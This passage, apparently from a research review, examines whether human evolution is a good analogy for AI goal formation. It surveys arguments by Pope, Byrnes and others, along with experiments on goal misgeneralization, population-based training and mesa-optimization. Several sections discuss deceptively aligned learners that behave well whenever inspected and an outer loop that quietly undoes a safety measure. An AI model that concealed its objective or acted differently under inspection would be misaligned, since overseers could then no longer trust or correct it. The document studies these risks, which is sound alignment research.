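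Several commenters thought Turner had underestimated what the genome can do. One pointed out that organisms were regulating their bodies and finding food and mates long before they had complex brains. Evolution could connect a new learning system to these existing mechanisms through internal signals such as hunger. Another described a process he called proxy matching, in which a simple inborn circuit responds to roughly the right thing early in life and a learned circuit gradually takes over from it. Imprinting in young birds seems to work this way, and as one would expect, it fails if the first moving thing they see is a person. Commenters also suggested that the genome could store a few compressed examples of a tree, which could be used to find the part of the finished brain that responds to them most strongly. *The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics to criticize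 shard theory, the wider account of human values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But if genes influence people's values, they could do so by adjusting how people learn, which Turner's argument allows.

Hunger and imprinting are both proxies, so those two replies explain how evolution can produce useful goals that differ from the outer criterion. If an outer loop has to specify goals before the learner has any concepts, it will probably have to use proxies too. Ordinary deep learning can keep adjusting a network while its concepts form, which removes part of the difficulty. But people training a network also can't point to the concept they want it to value, which is why Turner's comparison started with an engineer.

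### One loop or two

The best-known argument against drawing conclusions about AI from human evolution is Pope's (2023) *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It compares the speed of evolution with the speed of learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture would accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution does.

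Pope thinks this fully explains the sudden growth in human abilities: a great deal of learning had been going to waste, and then some of it was kept. AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning, because they put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result. Pope compares repeating the human case to using landmines as hubcaps, since developers would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop, and let it run unsupervised.

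He also rejects the usual description of contraception as a failure outside the training environment, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. A person born today learns from birth in modern surroundings. Modern and ancestral humans are therefore separate training runs of the same learning system on different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

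Zvi Mowshowitz answered these points one by one in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that it doesn't matter whether anyone builds the inner optimizer deliberately, and that it needs only to be better than the outer loop at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. He also argued that supervision can fail even when it is present, since natural selection still acts on human cultures but hasn't kept them aligned with reproduction. If modern humans are fresh training runs, he added, then their goals depend heavily on the details of their training data, which he did not find reassuring.

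Mowshowitz also questions whether the human case could provide no evidence. He argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, we would surely be more optimistic about AI, so what actually happened should make us at least a little less optimistic. A commenter on his post replied that this holds only if the same causes operate in human evolution and AI development and play the same role in each. Mowshowitz seems right that Pope's "no evidence" is too strong, but his argument doesn't establish how much evidence there is.

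In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit calls part of Pope's essay misleading about evolutionary history and singles out the claim that everything animals learn is lost when a generation dies. If we don't understand how culture led to the growth in human abilities, we can't be sure that AI lacks what caused it.

### Who designs the learning algorithm

Two years before Pope, Steven Byrnes made a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He says the analogy holds only if an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself once the search is over. He expects the first AGI (artificial general intelligence) to meet at most two of these conditions. Researchers may well use an automated search to tune a few settings,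 but he thinks they will write and understand the learning algorithm themselves.

Byrnes prefers a comparison that leaves out evolution, in which the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. The Wright brothers, similarly, studied soaring birds and then designed an aeroplane, without running an evolutionary search. Byrnes argues that automated search, including machine learning, works best for algorithms that are quick to run, so that they can be tried millions of times, and too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes trucks meets both conditions. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it can take weeks to run and usually rests on a few simple principles. He also argues that an algorithm nobody understood would run far more slowly, because engineers could not optimize it for their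 hardware. He doesn't consider his own scenario safe, and expects very difficult inner alignment problems either way.

One reader complained in the comments that Byrnes had ignored Clune's AI-GAs and a lot of work on evolved learning algorithms. The reader's examples included a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a search space that contained this method, and that running the best algorithm they found would first require writing perhaps thousands of lines of ordinary code. The search supplied only the loss function, which he estimated contains at most 104 bits of information and which the researchers could read and explain. He thought an outer loop was too slow to supply as much information as an incomprehensible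 learning algorithm would need.

Other readers pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although no one had programmed that ability into it. Byrnes did not think this kind of learning could amount to general intelligence by itself. Another commenter accepted that slow progress in meta-learning was evidence against the fully automated route, but took it to mean that the search would need more computation, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of the 10²⁸ he had once estimated. Another reader liked the evolution analogy for the looser reason that training shapes the large-scale structure of a network much as evolution shaped the regions of the brain, whoever wrote the training algorithm.

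### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", they use it to argue against the idea that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes as the intuitive view. In one example, a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between what engineers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about would be complicated and that engineers could not predict it.

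The philosopher William MacAskill replied that evolution is a good analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for explaining that a system may not do what it was trained for in new situations. He thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment will be. A defender of the book objected that MacAskill had misstated the chapter's argument and so had not answered it. Another critic asked why the chapter does not discuss selective breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce, and cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that careful breeding for friendliness might keep working until the animals' abilities were well beyond those of humans.

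As MacAskill's distinction helps show, the sucralose example supports the claim that a learned preference can persist without whatever made it useful. We can't infer from it how often this will happen when the people in charge are looking for it, because nobody supervised the evolution of human taste.

### Whether AI-GAs are the closest match

Pope and Byrnes both argue that AI developers don't do what evolution did, but an AI-GA would do it on purpose. Pope describes a process that starts many inner learners from scratch, lets them learn for a long time, makes one outer update and then deletes them. Apart from the number of steps, this is a fair description of Evolved Policy Gradients. Other systems match human evolution only in some respects.

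| | What happens to what a learner has learned | Where its objective comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Mostly lost at death, apart from culture | Inherited drives and lifetime learning |
| Ordinary deep learning | Stays in the weights | A written loss shapes the network, but not necessarily its aims |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | Discarded after each training run | An evolved loss |
| RL² | Cleared from memory after each trial | Nothing anyone wrote |
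| POET | Kept, and copied between courses | A written reward |
| Complete AI-GA | Depends on the design | The search, including any rewards it generates |

Pope calls the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness "an easily predicted consequence" of two levels of optimization. He means this as a reason not to worry about ordinary training, but if he is right, we should expect the same mismatch in an AI-GA with the same two levels. His point about separate training runs also applies to AI-GAs, because their products would keep learning in whatever surroundings they met after the search ended.

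Much the same is true of the other objections. Byrnes says the outer loop will not be the lead designer, but Clune proposes giving it that role. Turner's barrier applies to any search that must fix a loss function before the learner knows anything. The loss in Evolved Policy Gradients could respond only to the agent's recent history, much as a genome can respond to signals from the retina. Sotala is reassured that engineers can keep their criterion constant, but a complete AI-GA would keep generating new environments and possibly new rewards, which looks more like his examples of moths and bacteria.

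Even after these objections, the evolution analogy fits AI-GAs better than any other artificial case, at least where goals are concerned, but the objections also give reasons to doubt that anyone will build one successfully. Pope observes that MAML used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and that later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. He considers a much larger imbalance hopelessly inefficient. If he is right, the argument about AI-GAs applies to a machine that will never be competitive. Clune expects the opposite, and the evolution analogy can't settle which of them is right.

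The analogy fits the sudden jump in ability less well. Pope's explanation of the human jump requires that an enormous amount of learning be lost until something preserves it. POET already preserves what its walkers learn. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent lost its memory between tasks, but it spent only a few minutes on each, so it lost little. An AI-GA would be closer to the human case if its learners had long lives and could suddenly start leaving records for one another.

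Unlike evolution, even a complete AI-GA would have a designer who could inspect and edit the search while it was running. The designer could stop a line of agents that had begun to deceive, although this helps little if an agent's objective is hidden in its network's activity and the agent behaves well whenever anyone checks.

The designer would also choose the selection criterion. Survival and reproduction have no obvious connection with producing a mind that is good for anyone else, whereas a designer could select directly for helpfulness or honesty. A learner could still score well for some other reason, though, and specifying the criterion more closely makes the search less open-ended.

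The designer could also run the search again. Human evolution happened once, so nobody can tell which of its results were accidents. With several runs, a designer could change one condition at a time and see whether the learners' goals change with it. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that human-level intelligence would probably not appear if life started over, and report that the evidence on whether evolution repeats itself is mixed. If an artificial search were as unpredictable as Gould thought life was, one run with a good result would be weak evidence about the next. Repeating a search at the scale Clune has in mind would also be expensive, and a proxy that fits every training environment could persist in every run.

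### When a mismatch is welcome

Ecoffet and colleagues, who include Clune, argue that a gap between the outer criterion and the learner's goals can be valuable, while nearly everyone else in this dispute treats it as a fault. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the experimenter hopes to get), the explicit incentives (the pressure that drives the search) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue). In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives are usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but in an open-ended search they are more like rules of a game that the experimenter hopes will lead to something good.

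Ecoffet and colleagues then treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't seem to include that goal. Human desires began as proxies for that incentive and can now harm people. In rich countries, for example, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. But reason, which evolved because it helped people survive, also lets them ask where their desires come from and whether they are worth following. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is good about humanity resulted from this, including creativity, love, justice, spiritual experience and the flourishing of sentient life. They say a society devoted entirely to maximizing reproduction would eliminate such things as inefficient. They conclude that in an open-ended search it may be desirable for agents to transcend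 the incentives that produced them.

This is a good argument against assuming that perfect agreement with the outer criterion is always best. If the criterion is crude, a learner that pursued it literally and skillfully could be terrible, and one that departed from it might do better by the designer's own standards, depending on how it departed. People approve of how humans have departed from reproductive fitness, but they judge this with the values that the departure gave them. The learners an AI-GA produces might likewise approve of their own values even if the people who ran the search did not.

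Soares's second claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He admits that this is more open to dispute than his claim about humans. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a very capable system could probably pursue a meaningless goal, such as making paperclips, while fully understanding that it was meaningless. Humans can reflect on their inborn desires and overcome them to some degree, but other intelligent agents may not, and those that do may not end up with aims their designers would share.

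## Experiments on whether goals come apart, 2020 to 2026

The argument about nested loops includes three claims that can be tested separately: training can produce a network that optimizes internally, the network's goal can differ from the criterion that selected it, and an outer loop can cause the difference. Researchers can test these claims on artificial learners, although they can't rerun human evolution. Most experiments since 2020 have tested one claim at a time, and few have compared the same learners with and without an outer loop.

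### Short-sighted learners inside a longer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, made such a comparison. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess. A recommender that learns only from its latest prediction isn't rewarded for changing its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. They asked whether an outer loop would reveal this incentive.

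Their outer loop was population-based training (PBT), a 2017 method that trains many learners side by side. After every T steps of ordinary learning, PBT does the following:

1. It measures how well each learner is performing.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each copy includes the learned parameters as well as settings such as the learning rate.
3. It makes random changes to every learner's settings but leaves the parameters alone.

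Many outer loops can influence a learner only through its settings, but PBT also copies what a learner has learned, and learning then resumes from the copy. PBT can therefore select a behaviour directly, and it does so many times in one training run.

One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Here a learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

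| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. The learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which makes rewarded actions more likely, and counted only the immediate reward. Such a learner should defect, and they wanted it to, because a learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change its surroundings.

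Without PBT, the learners almost always passed this test. With PBT and a large population, they often ended up mostly cooperating, although the rewards and learning rule were the same. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy, and copying at shorter intervals gives PBT more chances to do so.

In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss was the squared error. The best immediate prediction was zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them raised the expected loss on that number by more than 0.25 but made the other number perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary training kept the guess near zero, while PBT often pushed it up.

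The obvious explanation is that population-based training (PBT) works on a longer timescale. It scores a learner on the last step of each interval, and by then a cooperative learner is benefiting from its earlier cooperation. The inner rule pushes learners towards defection, but with enough selection by PBT they cooperate.

But PBT also produced cooperation when T was 1, so timescale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because consecutive actions are correlated, so a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago and is being rewarded for it. In their example, five learners cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. The copy earns 1/2 on its first step, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector now earns −1/2.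 One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection favours cooperation again.

The researchers ran two more algorithms to distinguish between the explanations. One replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase the total reward over the last T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected under the timescale explanation. The other was a Q-learning agent that had no outer loop and also counted only immediate reward. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, because its current action was usually the same as its last one, and it credited the current action with reward that the last one had earned. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Such behaviour can therefore arise without an outer loop, though PBT needed no special start.

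### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with T set to 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

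Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender, a small neural network, learned only to predict the next click. PBT compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate.

With PBT, accuracy rose sooner, the users' interests changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. Better predictions could have caused some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with PBT changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not significantly affect these changes under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues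 think it is unsuitable here because the copies become less alike as their users change, so a recommender may need to behave differently in each copy.

Krueger and colleagues built the feedback between recommender and users into the simulation, so its results don't show how large the effect would be on a real site. The prisoner's dilemma is even simpler, but it gives the clearest evidence that an outer loop can change what learners do while their written objective stays the same.

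This effect is the opposite of the one feared in the 2019 argument about mesa-optimizers, in which a learner fails to take on the outer criterion. In this experiment, the learner's behaviour came to serve the outer loop's longer-term criterion at the expense of the short-sighted objective that people had given it. If the designer of an AI-GA kept the inner learners short-sighted as a safeguard against deceptive alignment, the outer loop could undo that safeguard without anyone noticing. But a policy that consists of one number can't plan or hold an objective, so the experiment shows only a change in behaviour and is not evidence about goals inside a learner.

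### Agents that stay competent and go to the wrong place

The second claim, that a learner's goal can differ from the criterion, has the most direct experimental support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video games, then changed the games so that the rewarded goal no longer coincided with the other goals the agents were most likely to have learned.

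In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

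Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In a replication by other researchers, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The 100,000 levels already varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end of the level until the researchers moved it.

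A little variation during training is not always enough. In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese and so loses little.

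In the keys-and-chests game, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

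*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) investigates regret-based training as a remedy and uses the same kind of task to show why ordinary training would miss the problem. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, it takes detours to collect keys and reaches the chests later.

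Langosco and colleagues think their agents may have learned to value keys because keys are more frequent than the reward and correlate with it. They cite work on evolved rewards by Singh and colleagues, in which an outer search selected a thirst penalty because it raised the score. The keys-and-chests agent, however, learned to value keys even though it trained on the true reward, and we can't tell from the experiment whether valuing keys helped it learn.

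### When a wrong goal counts as a goal

An agent that gets lost also fails to reach the coin, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply stopped working. Their definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

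A device here is a fixed rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second, meaning that they look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a goalless rule.

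The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they happened to cross a memorized route. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules and did not apply the test to their trained networks, because the sums quickly become too large to compute. The definition also considers only behaviour, so a simple reflex to move right could count as a goal if it produced a suitable path.

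Researchers also examined the two learned parts of the CoinRun agents, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates help to train the actor, much as Ackley and Littman's evaluation network trained its action network, although here the critic learns too. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases because it had learned to keep moving right. The critic's estimates would therefore have been a misleading guide to the agent's behaviour, which suggests that even a visible internal evaluation may not reveal an agent's goal.

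These experiments had one training loop. They support the premise that selecting on behaviour can leave the goal undetermined, and that premise applies equally to an outer loop that scores learners by their behaviour. But they don't show whether a second loop makes a mismatch more likely, or that the agents search for good plans. The networks had no memory, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

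### Preferences left over from earlier training

An AI-GA would train its agents in one environment after another, possibly with different rewards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how this kind of training affects an agent's goals. Their agents looked for an object in an 8-by-8 maze, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and then 96 copies of these agents each trained on a second object.

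Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. This made 276 kinds of test maze, with 100 episodes in each. Since training had never asked the agents to choose, the choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent and assumed that

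P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. An agent that tended to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. The fitted scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, so the preferences were fairly consistent even though nothing in training had required this.

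The scores also depended on each agent's training history. Agents often continued to value features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and the new object's other feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would come to value crosses strongly and black only weakly. Reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences.

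Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze where agents learned to reach a yellow line. When those agents later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. The proxy a network learns evidently depends on details of the objects, the network or the training, so a general rule such as "networks prefer shape" won't predict it.

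Brown and Young found that a simple model could predict preferences from an agent's training history. The model gives each agent a few adjustable quantities that determine its preferences, and simulates training by adjusting them in whatever direction makes reaching the rewarded object more likely. It predicted behaviour accurately, including for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. This is encouraging for forecasting the goals of trained agents, although the mazes are tiny and the features easy to list. In an AI-GA, the search would also decide the order of the environments, so an agent's goals might depend on a history that nobody planned, and the latest reward may not overwrite the earlier ones.

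### Gradient descent inside a transformer

None of the experiments so far tested for optimization inside a trained network. The best evidence for it comes from in-context learning in transformers, where a network learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, began with a mathematical observation. Suppose that a network receives N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and must predict the answer for a new input x. One way to learn from them is to fit a linear model, which predicts y as Wx, by reducing its squared error:

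L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the new input is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This sum weights each example's answer by how closely its input aligns with the new input. A layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that lets transformers use earlier inputs, can compute this sum exactly. The layer can therefore match the prediction of one gradient descent step without storing W.

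For example, suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x. With a step size of 0.4, one step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which is correct. But if the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, a step of the same size gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4, and every prediction is twice what it should be. The step size has to suit typical tasks, and in a trained network the outer loop sets it.

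Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training would find this solution. They trained one layer of linear attention on randomly generated tasks, each with a new rule and ten examples, and scored it on its prediction for one further input. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as a step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Its errors matched those of gradient descent even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Averaging its weights with the hand-derived ones did not change the errors, which suggests that the two sets of weights had the same structure.

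The network could hardly do these tasks without learning from examples, as in RL². *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a setup closer to language model training, in which transformers only had to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers, and the next item was that list multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. The matrix stayed fixed within a sequence but was drawn at random for each new one, so the network could not memorize it and had to estimate it from the sequence so far.

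The one-layer linear networks again learned a nearly exact step of gradient descent. For deeper linear networks, the researchers found a formula with 16 numbers per attention head that reproduced the behaviour of 3,200 trained parameters. In a standard transformer, the first layer learned to join neighbouring items into pairs. Later layers used these pairs as a small training set to improve a model of the sequence, which kept improving from layer to layer. The prediction errors of a seven-layer transformer closely matched those of seven steps of the proposed algorithm.

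For full transformers, this evidence is indirect, because two different procedures can make similar errors. The network might instead find the most similar earlier item and copy what came after it. The researchers tested this by replacing individual attention layers with linear ones, which can't copy so selectively. When the items were long lists of numbers, replacing any layer but the first did little harm, as expected if the network uses gradient descent.

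### Whether these networks contain an objective

Of these experiments, the work on transformers comes closest to finding an inner objective, since von Oswald and colleagues could write one down for the simplest networks: the squared error of the network's own predictions over the sequence so far. Training used the same kind of error on the same kind of prediction, so the inner and outer objectives agreed. The researchers describe the one-layer result as an in-context version of MAML, although here the network learned the inner loss during training.

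A small mismatch did appear when they gave the trained networks a different task. The input was now a list of questions and answers, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and the network had to answer the last question. Because its first layer pairs all neighbours, it treated y₁ as the answer to x₁ but also x₂ as the answer to y₁. A list of n examples therefore contributed n − 1 meaningless pairs. The network still learned from the list, but a specially trained separator between the examples improved its results considerably. The procedure still fitted a model to pairs by reducing squared error, but some of the pairs were wrong, so it partly optimized for something useless. A mesa-objective could go wrong in a similar way, though this one concerns only predictions and gives the network no reason to affect anything else.

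It is debatable whether these networks are mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, but the single step that a linear layer performs is just a weighted sum. The layer never computes the error or compares candidate models. The objective explains the form of the sum, but it may not exist separately in the network. Deeper networks refine their predictions over several layers, which is more like a search.

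Other descriptions may fit equally well. *Context Collapse* (2026) mentions research that explains in-context learning as inferring a hidden task from the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their algorithm is also a form of Bayesian inference, which is consistent with the earlier finding that small recurrent networks can learn Bayes-optimal behaviour. The same computation can therefore be described as optimization or as inference, and only the first description suggests that the network has an objective.

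It is also uncertain how widely the result holds. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear network learns to perform a step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained network will not perform plain gradient descent on this error. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues said they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process, and in their 2023 paper they called for more work outside controlled settings.

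### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A network that predicts the next item doesn't act on the world, so evidence from agents matters more for understanding goals. The planning agent in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that ran three rounds of computation before each move and trained for 250 million steps.

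The researchers guessed that, for each square, a planning agent would track whether and from which direction it would next step onto that square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict these facts from the network's activity. A probe can sometimes compute the answer itself from information about the puzzle, so they compared these probes with others given only the puzzle. The probes given the network's activity did far better. Each had only 160 parameters and used only the activity at the position corresponding to the square.

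The probes' readings for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, the routes grew from both ends, several at a time. In one example, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing these plans also changed what the agent did, which is stronger evidence of planning than the probes' readings alone.

The researchers found a planning procedure and signs that the network evaluates and revises its plans, but they did not identify an objective. Their probes decode the agent's planned actions, and nobody has found the part of the network that ranks one plan above another. Testing whether the agent pursues the goal the training reward requires, which is to get every box onto a target, or some substitute would take levels where the two conflict, like those Langosco and colleagues made for the coin.

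### Which claim each result supports

The results bear on the three claims as follows.

| Experiment | Optimization inside the network | Goal differs from the training criterion | Outer loop caused the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Not examined | Behaviour departed from the inner rule's objective and moved towards the outer criterion | Supported in toy settings |
| Coin, cheese and key games | Not examined | Supported, judging by behaviour | Not tested, since there was one loop |
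| Mazes with successive goals | Not examined | Supported, with preferences that depended on training history | Not tested, since there was no outer selection |
| Transformers on artificial sequences | Supported most strongly for one-layer linear networks | Objectives agreed in training, with a minor mismatch on a new task | Not tested |
| Sokoban | Supported by plans that affected behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |

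Each claim has some support, but the evidence comes from different systems, so the results can't simply be combined. The agents that ran past the coin may not have planned, and the Sokoban agent may have had the goal its training rewarded. No experiment described here shows an outer loop producing a network that searches in pursuit of a harmful inner objective and, as a result, makes a choice the outer criterion would have scored badly.

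Such an experiment looks feasible on a small scale. One could train a recurrent agent on many tasks in which reward always coincides with some visible feature, use probes to find its plans, and then separate the feature from the reward. To test whether an outer loop affects whether the plans lead to the feature or the reward, one could train similar agents on the same tasks and rewards, with and without selection by the loop.

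## Ways to shape what the outer loop selects

Even if the argument about proxies is right, an AI-GA, unlike evolution, has a designer, who might be able to produce learners with acceptable goals by choosing the right criterion and environments. Whether this works depends on where the goals would otherwise go wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. Goals can therefore go wrong in two places, because the explicit incentives can differ from the ideal objective and the agent incentives can differ from the explicit incentives.

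An outer alignment problem arises when the explicit incentives don't capture the ideal objective. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. If the agents pursue something other than the explicit incentives, that is an inner alignment problem. Letting people or a trained controller choose the incentives mainly addresses outer alignment. Inner alignment calls for other remedies, such as writing the learner's objective by hand, generating environments that expose proxies, or inspecting the learner's internals.

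In an open-ended search, the designer influences both steps only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. They offer few confident recommendations because hardly anyone had studied the problem when they wrote, and the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### What breeders have achieved

Selective breeding can change an animal's disposition as well as its body. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred wolves for docility and ended up with friendly, useful dogs, and that foxes became tame within only 30 generations of selection. The breeders did not need to understand a fox's brain, and they started with animals that evolution had already produced. This suggests that a designer could run an open-ended search first and then breed its products for good behaviour.

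Other interventions in nature have gone badly. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with a problem, and the toads did great ecological damage without solving it. This shows how hard it is to predict the effects of adding something to a complex system, but we can learn little about breeding from it, since nobody bred the toads for the job. The "killer bees" are a more relevant example, because their dangerous temperament was a side effect of an attempt to increase honey production, whereas the fox breeders selected for temperament itself.

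So selection can change a disposition if the breeder can observe it and selects for it. Foxes are also easy to judge in one important respect, because a fox can't work out what the breeder is looking for and act tame until the selection is over. The 2019 argument about deceptive alignment concerns learners that could do this.

### Writing the learner's objective by hand

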